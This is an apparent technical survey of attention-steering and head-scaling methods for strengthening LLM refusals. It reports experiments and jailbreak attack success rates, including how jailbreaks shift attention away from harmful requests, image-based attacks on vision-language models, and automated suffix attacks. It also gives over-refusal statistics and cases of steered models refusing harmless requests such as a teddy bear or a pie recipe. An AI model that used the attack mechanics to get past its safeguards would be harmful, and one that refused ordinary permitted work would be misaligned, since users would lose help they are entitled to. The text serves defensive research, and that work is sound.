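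This probably happened because Zhang and colleagues highlighted the formatting instruction at the end of the prompt, while the answer was in the biography, whose attention weights PASTA cuts by a factor of 100 in the steered heads before rescaling. In the plain occupation task, they highlighted the first sentence of the biography, which usually states the occupation, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 95.3%. In the pronoun task, they also highlighted the final instruction and asked for the occupation, but they scored only the replaced pronouns and how repetitive the text was, so a wrong occupation would not have affected the scores.

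Whether steering makes answers less accurate depends on which heads are steered. When the test task was included in selecting the heads, LLaMA-7B gave the right answer in 88% of its valid outputs, almost as often as without steering. A score that only measures whether the model followed the instruction will not reveal a bad choice of heads.

### Steering every head

SpotLight skips profiling and steers every head, and Venkateswaran and Contractor offer some evidence that this also improves results. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they compared steering all heads with steering a single head, all the heads in a single layer, and the same head number in every layer. They tested each on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Steering one head or one layer gave erratic results that were often worse than no steering. Steering one head in every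 layer beat no steering, and steering all heads did best. However, PASTA steers dozens of heads together, so a comparison with single heads doesn't show that steering all heads is better than steering a well-chosen group.

They also compared the two methods on seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, setting SpotLight's target to 10% and steering 75 heads with PASTA. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43% of IFEval prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight.

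These gains start from a strangely low baseline. Venkateswaran and Contractor report 42% for unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, whereas *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* reports 73.5% for the same model on the same benchmark. Both groups had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, but they used different models to do it. They may also count near misses differently. The gap of more than 30 points between the baselines is far larger than any gain from steering here, so part of SpotLight's improvement could come from compensating for something in the setup.

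SpotLight also helped in longer conversations, which matters for safety instructions because they usually come at the start. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave the models five instructions and then five successive requests. From the first reply to the last, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two passages out of ten, the average rate of exact answers rose from about 50% to 55%. The experimenters highlighted the two passages that held the answer. A real system wouldn't know which ones to highlight, so the result shows only that the model can use a correct highlight.

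### Over-focus

Attention weights sum to one, so boosting attention to an instruction reduces attention to the rest of the prompt, including the user's question. If the boost is too large, the model attends so much to the instruction that it neglects the question. Guardieiro and colleagues call this over-focus.

Their account treats each attention layer as a device that applies if-then rules. Some of the rules come from the instruction and the others from everything else in the prompt and the reply so far. Suppose that $n$ rules from the instruction and $k$ competing rules apply at some step. Before steering, each gets an equal weight of $1/(n+k)$. Multiplying the instruction's part by $M$ changes the weights to

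$$\text{each instruction rule: } \frac{M}{nM+k} \qquad \text{each competing rule: } \frac{1}{nM+k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and $M = 5$, the weight of each competing rule drops from 1/10 to 1/14. In this theory, steering helps because a jailbreak that works by overriding the instruction would need to be 1.4 times as forceful to have the same effect. But a harmless detail in the user's question is also a competing rule, so its weight falls by the same factor. With $M = 20$, the factor for both is 2.9. The method can't distinguish hostile text from useful text, so it weakens both.

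Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that moderate boosting is harmless as long as the competing rules keep enough weight to take effect. The safe range depends on constants of the idealised model that nobody can measure in a real one, so engineers still have to find it by trial. The theory also suggests that a long reply dilutes the boost, because the count $k$ includes at least one rule for every step generated so far.

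To check the predictions, they trained a small model on synthetic logic problems and attacked it with text designed to make it drop or ignore rules. With a larger $B$, the attacker generally had to repeat the text more times. On problems without an attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as $B$ rose from 0 to 2.5, a multiplier of about 12. These results fit the theory, but the problems use the same kind of logic that the theory assumes.

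A language model that over-focuses on an instruction can neglect the question it was asked. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer as if it felt sad, then asked how it would define art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the model filled its reply with sighs but still described art as a reflection of human experience. With a target of 0.4, it only announced its deep sadness and repeated parts of the instruction. With InstABoost, it stayed on the subject of art even at a multiplier of 19.

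They blame SpotLight's varying bias, which can leave too little attention for the user's text, and support this with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the instruction gets at least the target share of attention, but Venkateswaran and Contractor's derivation implies that a boosted instruction gets at most that share. The total attention on the instruction can't be the whole explanation either. In a head where the instruction starts with 10%, a SpotLight target of 0.4 raises its share to 31% and a multiplier of 19 raises it to 68%, yet SpotLight was the method that lost track of the user's question.

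A more plausible cause is that SpotLight takes the extra attention from heads that attended mostly to the user's words. With a target of 0.4, it gives the instruction at least 29% of the attention in every head, including those where the instruction had almost none. InstABoost changes those heads less. No one seems to have tested this directly, but a simple experiment would be to apply SpotLight only in heads where the instruction already has a noticeable share of the attention.

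### InstABoost against the other two

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B over 15 tasks. In the emotion tasks, the model must express one of six emotions while answering a question, and a classifier checks whether it did. In the persona tasks, it must answer as if it sought power or wealth. The other tasks test factual answers and the removal of toxic language. Success rates are percentages with 95% confidence intervals. Another language model scored fluency from 0 to 2, and the figure given is the unweighted average of the six emotion-task scores.

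| Method | Persona | Emotion | Factual answers | Toxicity | Fluency (emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no steering | 86.0 ± 5 | 69.3 ± 5 | 62.5 ± 7 | 64.0 ± 10 | 1.76 |
| PASTA | 88.5 ± 4 | 82.3 ± 4 | 56.0 ± 7 | 58.0 ± 9 | 1.81 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 ± 6 | 92.7 ± 3 | 58.0 ± 7 | 58.0 ± 9 | 1.42 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 ± 3 | 88.0 ± 4 | 62.5 ± 7 | 62.0 ± 9 | 1.74 |

In all four columns of success rates, InstABoost's interval overlaps with that of its better rival. SpotLight scores higher than InstABoost on emotion, and on factual answers and toxicity, none of the methods beats simply writing the instruction in the prompt. InstABoost is a reasonable default because it comes close to the best method in every column and never falls far below the unsteered model, whereas SpotLight is seven points below the unsteered model on personas. These results don't prove that InstABoost is the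 better method, but overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equal either, and a question-by-question comparison might show a difference.

With Gemma 7B, the ranking of the methods varied by task. InstABoost scored 84% to PASTA's 34% on free-form questions about wealth, but PASTA scored 58% to InstABoost's 34% on those about power.

SpotLight's low fluency comes mostly from the anger, fear and sadness tasks. The tuning probably contributed. Guardieiro and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximize its success rate while keeping average fluency at 1 or above, so a method could lose nearly half of the fluency scale for a few more successes. An engineer who cared more about readable answers would choose a lower attention target for SpotLight and might see a smaller difference. PASTA and InstABoost are about equal on fluency. Activation steering with a difference-in-means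 vector did worse than all three on the emotion tasks, with 52.7% success and an average fluency of about 1.2.

The paper plots relevance, meaning whether the reply engages with the question, against steering strength. On the sadness task and the free-form questions about power, SpotLight's relevance fell steeply as the target rose, while InstABoost's declined a little. The plots put SpotLight targets from 0.1 to 0.9 on the same axis as InstABoost multipliers from 3 to 19, but equal positions on that axis don't mean equal amounts of attention, and the tuned SpotLight never went above a target of 0.3. The curves therefore show mainly that SpotLight is easier to overdo. They are weaker evidence that it is worse at a sensible setting. The relevance score also gives a zero to replies such as "I cannot answer that", so a developer who used it on harmful queries would mark down correct refusals.

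InstABoost outperforms the other methods most clearly on the paper's "jailbreak" tasks. These tasks measure whether the steered model complies with harmful requests, so the results are no evidence that InstABoost makes models refuse them.

### DIRECTER and the check on each word

A fixed-strength method applies the same setting at every word, whether or not the instruction matters there. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* introduces DIRECTER, which checks each steered word against what the unsteered model would have written.

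The study first shows that Llama-3.1-8B followed instructions less well with SpotLight at a fixed target of 0.3 than with no steering. The researchers wrote their own version of SpotLight because they found no official code, and they describe 0.3 as the SpotLight paper's recommendation. Venkateswaran and Contractor report using 0.1 for all models and tasks, so the higher figure may come from an earlier version of their paper. The table also includes a test that combines school mathematics problems with a JSON format. As in the 2023 JSON task, the researchers highlighted the formatting instruction but not the problem.

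| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, whole prompts | Valid format | Correct maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

This repeats the GPT-J result on a much better model. With SpotLight at 0.3, the format was almost always right, but most of the answers were wrong. At 0.1, steering fixed most of the formatting errors and lowered accuracy by four points. PASTA's results are less informative because the DIRECTER paper profiled it with only ten or eleven examples per task. The experimenters also chose the milder settings using IFEval itself, so those IFEval scores are probably slightly too high.

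DIRECTER multiplies the key vectors of the instruction's tokens by 100, which also multiplies each head's scores for those tokens by 100, whether positive or negative. A head with slightly positive scores for some part of the instruction will then attend to almost nothing else, and a head with negative scores for the instruction will stop attending to it. Because the effect on each head is nearly all-or-nothing, DIRECTER controls the strength of steering by changing how many layers it steers.

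After reading the prompt, it steers one layer at a time, measures how far this disturbs the attention layers' inputs and outputs, and ranks the layers by the size of the effect. It then repeats the following steps for each token of the reply:

1. Run the model without steering and note the probability of its most likely token.
2. If the second most likely token has less than half that probability, keep the unsteered result and skip the remaining steps.
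3. Otherwise, run the model again with all layers steered and see which token it now prefers.
4. Accept the steered result if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own favourite.
5. If not, drop the less influential half of the layers and try again, from 32 layers to 16 and so on down to one. If every attempt fails, use the unsteered result.

Suppose a user wants the whole reply in quotation marks, and the unsteered model gives "The" a probability of 50% and an opening quotation mark 30%. If steering makes the quotation mark most likely, DIRECTER accepts it, because 30% is more than half of 50%. It would reject a word that the unsteered model gave only 2%, and try again while steering fewer layers.

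The check accounts for most of DIRECTER's improvement. When the number of steered layers was fixed, steering one or two improved IFEval scores slightly, and steering more lowered them steeply. Adding the check to PASTA and SpotLight at their strong settings also undid much of the damage. The layer ranking matters less. The average of IFEval's two scores was 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with DIRECTER, and 80.2% when DIRECTER removed layers in random order. Steering randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction still gave 79.2%, give or take about a point, so some of the improvement may have little to do with attending to the instruction.

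A separate model judged whether the replies completed the underlying task, ignoring formatting. DIRECTER's replies did so 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.8% without steering, 85.7% for SpotLight at 0.1 and 81.1% for PASTA at the milder setting. But on Llama-3.2-1B, DIRECTER improved IFEval by only 0.3 points, and on Qwen-2.5-7B the milder SpotLight beat DIRECTER by half a point. On the mathematics test, putting worked examples in the prompt without steering did as well as DIRECTER, with 98.9% valid formats and 87.1% correct answers.

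The check is a drawback for refusal because it stops steering from producing any word to which the unsteered model gives a low probability. If a jailbreak has raised the probability of starting with "Sure" to 90% and left 2% for "I", DIRECTER will skip the steering when it is needed to produce a refusal. A lower threshold would allow the refusal, but it would also allow more of the errors that the check is meant to catch.

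### Running alongside fast attention code

Modern systems usually compute attention with programs such as FlashAttention, which process the prompt in blocks and never store the full table of attention weights. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, that table has 64 million entries per head, so a layer with 32 heads would need about 4 gigabytes to store its tables at two bytes per entry.

PASTA and SpotLight can't use the fast code as it stands because they need the attention weights, which PASTA changes and SpotLight uses to measure the instruction's share of attention. Venkateswaran and Contractor acknowledge that SpotLight rules out some caching optimisations and uses more memory. When neither the baseline nor SpotLight used such optimisations, SpotLight raised the average time per IFEval reply from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds on Granite 3.1 8B. InstABoost's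 constant doesn't depend on the current attention weights, so it should be easier to build into fast code, though the published version also edits the weights.

Changing the keys, as DIRECTER does, avoids the problem because the fast code takes keys as input and runs the same way however they were produced. DIRECTER's throughput was about 16% below that of the unsteered model and more than twice that of the reimplemented SpotLight, even though DIRECTER often runs the model several times per token.

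*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* presents SEKA (spectral editing key amplification), which also edits the keys. Before deployment, SEKA compares keys from contrasting prompts to find the directions that distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. It does this with a spectral decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. When the model runs, SEKA amplifies the part of each highlighted key that lies along those directions, then passes the edited keys to the ordinary attention code. An adaptive version combines several sets of directions according to the prompt. Editing the keys solves the runtime problem, but someone still has to decide how much to amplify them, and too much will draw attention away from the user's question, as with the other methods.

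## Using attention steering to enforce refusal

To enforce refusal with attention steering, an engineer writes a safety instruction and makes the model attend to it more strongly. None of the PASTA, SpotLight or InstABoost experiments described so far tests this. Guardieiro and colleagues name refusal boundaries among the rules that boosting could protect, but their results on jailbreak tasks suggest at most that attention to an instruction can weaken refusal. Few if any studies appear to have tested whether boosting can strengthen refusal under attack, or how much it would degrade responses to benign queries. The procedure below therefore extrapolates from how the methods work on other instructions.

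### From a written rule to a steered one

1. Write the instruction and put it in the system prompt, ahead of the user's message, so that every token of the message can attend to it. It should describe what to answer as well as what to refuse, because steering strengthens the whole text.
2. Mark it by recording the positions of its tokens once the software has applied the chat template. If the software instead looks for marker characters in the prompt, a user could type the same characters around text of their own and have the model emphasise that.
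3. For PASTA, choose the heads with a profiling run scored on refusals. SpotLight and InstABoost skip this step.
4. Choose the strength by sweeping from weak to strong on a validation set, recording the ASR and the ORR at each setting. The weakest setting that meets the ASR target is usually the one to keep, given the risk of over-focus.
5. Test on new queries of four kinds: plain harmful ones, jailbroken ones, ordinary benign ones, and benign ones that sound dangerous.

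The test should compare the steered model with an unsteered model given the same instruction and an unsteered model given no instruction. Otherwise the engineer may credit steering with an improvement that came from the instruction itself. Boosting a neutral sentence of the same length is also a useful control, because boosting randomly chosen tokens produced part of the gain in the DIRECTER study. If the neutral sentence lowers the ASR just as much, the boost is probably disrupting the attack rather than enforcing the rule.

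### What the instruction costs before any steering

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a safety instruction on its own. The team, mostly from Google, gave Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, a one-sentence instruction to answer clearly and honestly and to "strictly refuse any requests that solicit dangerous, toxic, or unethical content". They tested it on 100 harmful queries, each paired with a very similar harmless one. For example, a request for a phishing email was paired with a request for an email asking users for their login details. The model wrote five replies to each query, and a second model judged whether they were refusals.

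| Model and instruction | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no instruction | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, one sentence | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 275 words | 4.6% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one sentence | 2.4% | 26.1% |

The sentence roughly halved the ASR and raised over-refusal by eight points. The longer instruction brought the ASR below 5%, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless queries. An engineer can therefore already reduce one kind of error by rewriting the prompt, while increasing the other. Attention steering is worth its complexity only if it improves on this, for example by giving a lower ASR than a longer instruction at the same ORR.

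These over-refusal rates were measured on borderline queries, which are rare in ordinary traffic. If 1% of 10,000 queries were harmful and 5% of the benign ones were as borderline as the test queries, the sentence would stop about 13 more harmful answers and cause about 40 more wrongful refusals. That may be an acceptable trade-off, but boosting the instruction will probably raise the ORR further.

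### The objection that boosting cannot suppress

Dherin and colleagues object to attention boosting for this reason. PASTA and InstABoost make an instruction stronger on every input. SpotLight does less when the instruction already has enough attention, but it never reduces that attention. So none of these methods can weaken the instruction on a harmless query where its wording triggers a false refusal. Dherin and colleagues did not test this objection experimentally, leaving comparisons with steering methods to future work.

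The objection correctly describes the published rules, but it has less force when a gate, a test that decides whether to steer, comes first. With a gate, the engineer boosts the instruction only on queries that look harmful, so most benign queries are processed without the boost, though the instruction is still in the prompt. In the Gemma test, even a perfect gate of this kind would leave the ORR at 19.6%, eight points above the rate without the instruction. The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, because a gate on boosting can prevent new over-refusal but can't remove the over-refusal that the instruction itself causes.

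Removing it requires reducing the model's attention to the instruction on benign queries, which InstABoost could do by adding a negative constant to the instruction's scores. A multiplier of 0.1, for example, would cut the instruction's share of a head's attention from 10% to about 1%. It would be simpler for the software to run the gate first and leave the instruction out of the prompt when the query looks benign.

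The table compares these options. The first two rows give the measured rates for Gemma 3 1B. The other rows are illustrative. They assume that boosting the instruction everywhere gives an ASR of 5% and an ORR of 35%, and that the gate fires on 90% of harmful queries and 10% of benign ones.

| Setup | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction (measured) | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Instruction, no steering (measured) | 13.8% | 19.6% |
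| Boosted on every query (invented) | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| Boosted only when the gate fires | 5.9% | 21.1% |
| Boosted when the gate fires, otherwise removed | 7.2% | 13.9% |

Removing the instruction when the gate doesn't flag a query recovers most of the lost benign answers. It raises the ASR slightly, because harmful queries that the gate misses are now processed without the instruction. But this arithmetic assumes that the gate's errors are random, and they may well not be. If its false alarms occur on the same queries that the instruction makes the model refuse, the ORR stays near 20% and removing the instruction barely helps. The objection then depends on how accurate the gate is on borderline queries.

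It might also be possible to hold the ORR down without a gate. Boosting strengthens whatever text the engineer marks, and a safety instruction usually includes a part about being helpful. The engineer could mark a sentence such as "answer questions that only sound dangerous" along with the refusal rule. A small experiment could test whether a model would weigh the two correctly.

### Tuning the instruction: the safety operator

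Dherin and colleagues propose changing the instruction instead of the attention computation, so that the instruction has a strong effect on harmful queries and a weak one on harmless queries. This requires a way to measure how strongly an instruction affects a given query.

They run the model twice on the same query, with and without the instruction, and look at the last token before the reply. Let $A_{\text{safe}}$ be the vector that enters a layer's feed-forward block with the instruction present, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ the vector without it. They define the safety operator as the matrix

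$$S = I + \frac{(A_{\text{safe}} - A_{\text{clean}})\,A_{\text{clean}}^{\top}}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying $A_{\text{clean}}$ by $S$ gives $A_{\text{safe}}$, so the matrix captures what the instruction did to that token at that point in the network.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't change. All of the eigenvalues of $S$ equal 1 except one, which is

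$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{safe}} \cdot A_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{safe}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert}\cos\theta$$

with $\theta$ for the angle between the two vectors. If the clean vector is (2, 0) and the instruction turns it into (3, 1), then $\lambda$ is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. An instruction with no effect has a $\lambda$ of 1.

The training objective follows directly. Dherin and colleagues adjust the instruction to minimise

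$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\lambda^2\right] + \rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[(1-\lambda^2)^2\right]$$

averaged over a range of layers. The first term rewards a large eigenvalue on harmful queries, and the second penalises any departure from 1 on harmless ones. The suppression weight $\rho$ sets how much the second term counts.

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is an imperfect measure of influence. If the instruction turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), $\lambda$ is exactly 1 even though the vector has changed. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ near 1 means no effect only if the two vectors stay closely aligned, and they report cosines above 0.9. But by their formula, a cosine of 0.9 with $\lambda = 1$ still allows a change 48% as long as the clean vector. The eigenvalue also measures only how far an instruction stretches the activation, so only the behavioural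 tests can show whether more stretching means more refusals of the right queries.

The main version starts with the original instruction and uses gradient descent to change the vectors that represent its tokens. The result is a "soft" instruction, a list of vectors that no longer corresponds to any words. The other versions keep the original sentence and append a suffix made of free vectors, arbitrary tokens or roughly readable English. All the optimisation happens before deployment, and the model then runs normally, with no edits to its attention weights.

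Dherin and colleagues tried 16 values of $\rho$ between 0 and 5,000. At 5 or below, training generally drove the ASR under 2% and the ORR above 50%. At 1,000 or above, the results stayed near those of the original sentence. Between these ranges, some soft instructions had both a lower ASR and a lower ORR than the sentence. The best, at $\rho = 10$, lowered the ASR by 3.9 points and the ORR by 4.0.

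| Instruction for Gemma 3 1B | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Original sentence | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Soft instruction | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Sentence plus free vectors | 9.1% | 20.9% |
| Sentence plus arbitrary tokens | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Sentence plus readable suffix | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| DRO, an earlier method | 8.9% | 10.7% |

The soft instruction removes about half of the over-refusal that the sentence introduced and also blocks a few more harmful queries. Both gains on the test set are modest, but their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. These intervals cover only the randomness of the model's replies to a fixed set of queries. Four points on 100 queries is about four queries, and a new set of queries could easily change the figure by that much.

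DRO, or directed representation optimization, did better on both measures. It also tunes the vectors of a safety instruction, but it uses a trained classifier to push the model's top-layer activations toward refusal on harmful queries and away from it on harmless ones. Dherin and colleagues ran it on the same data and stress that it was less reliable. Of the DRO checkpoints that looked better than the sentence during development, 64% were still better on the test set, compared with 10 of 11 for the soft instruction. Someone with a validation set who needs only one good instruction might still prefer DRO.

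The suppression weight $\rho$ also gives less predictable control than the summary suggests. Some soft instructions beat the sentence in development at $\rho = 10$ and at four values from 500 upward, but none did at the eight values between 20 and 350. The number of training steps also mattered, so an engineer would have to search over checkpoints as well as values of $\rho$.

The weakest result was on XSTest, which measures over-refusal. With the original sentence, Gemma 3 1B refused 44.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts. All 11 selected soft instructions raised this rate, to a median of 52.9%. Training had made them better at separating the paired queries it used, but the improvement didn't carry over to a different kind of harmless query. The suffixes of arbitrary tokens did better, with 3 of 11 improving both measures.

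On Gemma 3 4B, the ASR with the sentence was already 2.4%, which left little room for improvement, though one soft instruction lowered the ORR by 4.6 points with almost no change in the ASR. Tuning every vector of the 275-word instruction on the 1B model mostly failed, with six of the eight versions tested raising the ORR by 17 to 45 points. All the evidence comes from two sizes of one small model family, so the same method may not work on a model a hundred times larger.

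### Sharpening attention to the request

Boosting attention to an instruction also draws attention away from the harmful request, which the model has to recognise to refuse it. This is a concern because Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found in *Attention Slipping* that as an attack becomes more effective, the model attends less to the harmful part of the query. For Gemma 2 9B, they compared each head's attention to the harmful request with and without the surrounding attack text. The median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of an automated attack to about 0.3 at the end. They saw the same tendency in three other models and with two other types of attack.

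Their defence, Attention Sharpening, needs no safety instruction and no head selection. It concentrates each head's attention on the prompt tokens that already score highest. With $P$ for the prompt's tokens and $s_{ij}$ for the scores before the softmax, the rule for each token of the reply is

$$a'_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{m \in P} a_{im}\Big)\,\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{m \in P}\exp(s_{im}/T)} \qquad j \in P$$

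The temperature $T$ is below 1, which widens the gaps between scores. The first factor keeps the prompt's total share of attention unchanged. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2 for "safely", "pick" and "locks", a temperature of 0.5 changes the weights from 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87.

As the example shows, sharpening favours whichever text already gets the most attention. If that is the harmful request, the model may recognise it and refuse. If it is the attack text, Hu and colleagues suggest, the model may lose track of the request and write something harmless. Both outcomes lower the ASR, because their judge checks only whether a reply is harmful. Part of the method's success may therefore come from confusion rather than refusal, and their figures don't separate the two.

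They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, choosing a temperature for each. The test prompts were attacks that had already succeeded, so the ASR without a defence was 100% by construction. With sharpening it averaged 51%, ranging from 28% for Gemma 2 to 75% for Mistral. Testing only on successful attacks makes any defence look better than it is, since almost any disturbance will break some attacks that only just worked. A second test, which ran the automated attack against the defended model, is more informative. The average ASR fell from 42% without the defence to 34% at $T = 0.4$ and 23% at $T = 0.2$.

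Hu and colleagues measured benign performance with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions on which a judge model compares each reply with one from an older model. The average win rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7%, with larger drops at lower temperatures. They describe the trade-off between safety and usefulness as inevitable for their method. They didn't measure over-refusal, and everyday instructions would reveal little of it. Sharpening adds no computation. Token Highlighter, an earlier defence that shrinks the vectors of suspicious tokens, had slightly better averages, with an ASR of 48% and a win rate of 82.9%, but it needs a backward pass through the model for every query.

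### Turning down image tokens

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. An encoder converts the image into visual tokens, which join the text tokens in the prompt. Adding even a blank image can weaken a model's refusals. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence, DTR, that reduces the influence of individual visual tokens separately for each query. Unlike the boosting methods, DTR works by lowering weights.

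DTR starts from a refusal direction $r$, computed as a difference in means from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts. For each incoming query $x$, it assigns every visual token a weight between 0 and 1 and searches for the set of weights $w$ that maximises

$$\frac{f(x_w)\cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} - \mu\,\lVert f(x) - f(x_w)\rVert$$

where $f$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and $x_w$ is the query with its visual tokens reweighted. The first term moves the activation toward refusal. The second penalises distance from the original activation, and $\mu$ was 0.1. About four steps of gradient descent are enough, after which DTR discards the visual tokens with the lowest weights.

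The method has no separate step for deciding which queries need reweighting. Jiang and colleagues compared 100 jailbreak queries with 100 benign ones and found that reweighting the image moved the jailbreaks much further toward refusal. A plausible reason is that the attack image was keeping the model from refusing, so reducing the image's weight lets the text trigger a refusal. The text of a benign query would not trigger one, and its image weights stay high.

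On LLaVA with a Llama 2 language model, DTR cut the ASR of the strongest attack in the HADES benchmark from 56.9% to 15.9%. Two rival defences did almost as well, at 16.8% and 17.6%, so the stronger case for DTR is how well it preserves the model's vision-language abilities. The table gives scores on MM-Vet, which tests these abilities.

| MM-Vet ability | No defence | DTR |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 33.4 | 30.6 |
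| Mathematics | 29.2 | 23.8 |
| Spatial awareness | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| Recognition | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Knowledge | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Language generation | 45.0 | 44.4 |

DTR lowers the unweighted average from 39.7 to 38.2, while the rival at 17.6% lowers it to 30.7. Jiang and colleagues call the losses in text reading, mathematics and knowledge negligible. That is hard to accept for mathematics, where the model lost 5.4 points, nearly a fifth of its score. Mathematical questions about images often depend on a single digit or label, so accuracy on them may drop first when a method discards visual tokens. MM-Vet measures a model's ability rather than its willingness to answer, so it can't show how often DTR makes a model refuse a harmless question, such as one about a photograph of a kitchen knife.

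DTR increases the time per benign query only slightly, from 3.7 to 4.0 seconds. Jiang and colleagues only approximated a test against an informed attacker, by removing the highest- or lowest-weighted visual tokens and recording the effect on the replies. They leave attacks designed to defeat DTR to future work.

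## Strengthening the attention heads involved in refusal

An engineer can also leave a head's attention weights alone and change how much the head adds to the residual stream. If $W_h o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds, the layer's attention update becomes

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h \beta_h\, W_h o_h$$

The factor $\beta_h$ scales the contribution of attention head $h$ and is normally 1. Setting it to 2 doubles the contribution, 0.5 halves it and 0 removes it. Unlike attention steering, scaling heads does not require a written safety instruction.

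Suppose a head adds (3, 1) to the model's activations on a harmful query and (0.2, 1) on a benign one, where the first number is the push toward refusal and the second is the push toward something unrelated, such as formal wording. Doubling the head's output gives (6, 2) and (0.4, 2). The push toward refusal grows by only 0.2 on the benign query, but the unrelated push grows by 1 on both queries. Scaling the head can therefore make a model's answers to benign queries worse even if the model is still willing to answer them.

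### Six heads in Llama 2

Early experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat showed that a few attention heads can be enough to cause a refusal. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", differing only in the object. They saved the model's activations on a harmful instruction and copied some of them into a run on a harmless one. Six heads in layers 5 to 10 stood out. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs at a single position in the chat template, the model offered to help with a pie but warned that it could not provide a recipe with illegal ingredients.

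Doubling the copied outputs as well made the model refuse outright. It declined to explain how to make a teddy bear on the grounds that this meant creating a living being, and also refused requests about quilts, poems and websites.

These are individual replies rather than refusal rates, and the doubled outputs came from harmful queries. The six heads don't normally produce this signal on harmless instructions, so doubling their own output there should have much less effect. The experiment is better evidence about false alarms, where something in a benign query activates these heads and the model may refuse even though its reply correctly identifies the request, as it did with the one about a pie.

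### Circuit-guided weight scaling

*From Detection to Refusal* uses scaling as a defence and separates the heads that respond to a harmful word from those that push the reply toward refusal. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb from everyday items and the same request about a model. The study used 51 pairs.
2. Find the detection heads, which attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. With $n$ for the last token of the prompt and $t$ for the word that differs, each head's score is the average over the pairs of $a_{nt}^{\text{harmful}} - a_{nt}^{\text{neutral}}$. A head that gives "bomb" 40% of its attention and "model" 5% scores 0.35 on that pair.
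3. Let the model reply to both prompts, average the residual stream over each reply, and take the difference in means as the refusal direction $d$ for each layer.
4. Find the refusal heads, which add the most along $d$ while the model replies to harmful prompts.
5. Find the safety neurons in the same way. A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.
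6. Multiply the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads by 2, and those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5.

In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads of each type. The selection was fairly stable when the researchers repeated it on random subsets of 80% of the pairs. The lists of refusal heads overlapped by 79 to 97%, depending on the model.

To check that the two types of head are connected, the researchers copied the detection heads' output from the harmful run into the neutral run. In five of the six models, this closed 39 to 71% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. In Llama 3 it closed only 18%, so refusal in that model probably depends more on other routes.

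The score for refusal heads uses only replies to harmful prompts, so heads that push toward refusal on every query can also score highly. In Llama 2, the selected refusal heads contributed 0.235 along the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 0.148 on neutral ones, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio for the detection heads was 3.3.

### Safety gains

The study tested six open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Llama 2, Mistral, Guanaco, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Among the attacks, GCG automatically searches for nonsensical suffixes, and ADV-LLM uses a language model tuned to produce jailbreaks. The table shows the paper's safety rates converted into ASRs, and its first two columns give averages over the six models.

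| Components scaled | ASR, GCG | ASR, ADV-LLM | ASR, ADV-LLM, Llama 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 91.0% | 86% |
| Detection heads | 34.2% | 64.5% | 63% |
| Refusal heads | 36.0% | 71.3% | 46% |
| Safety neurons | 27.8% | 65.7% | 77% |
| Both types of head | 24.8% | 49.8% | 11% |
| Heads and neurons | 14.5% | 43.8% | 73% |

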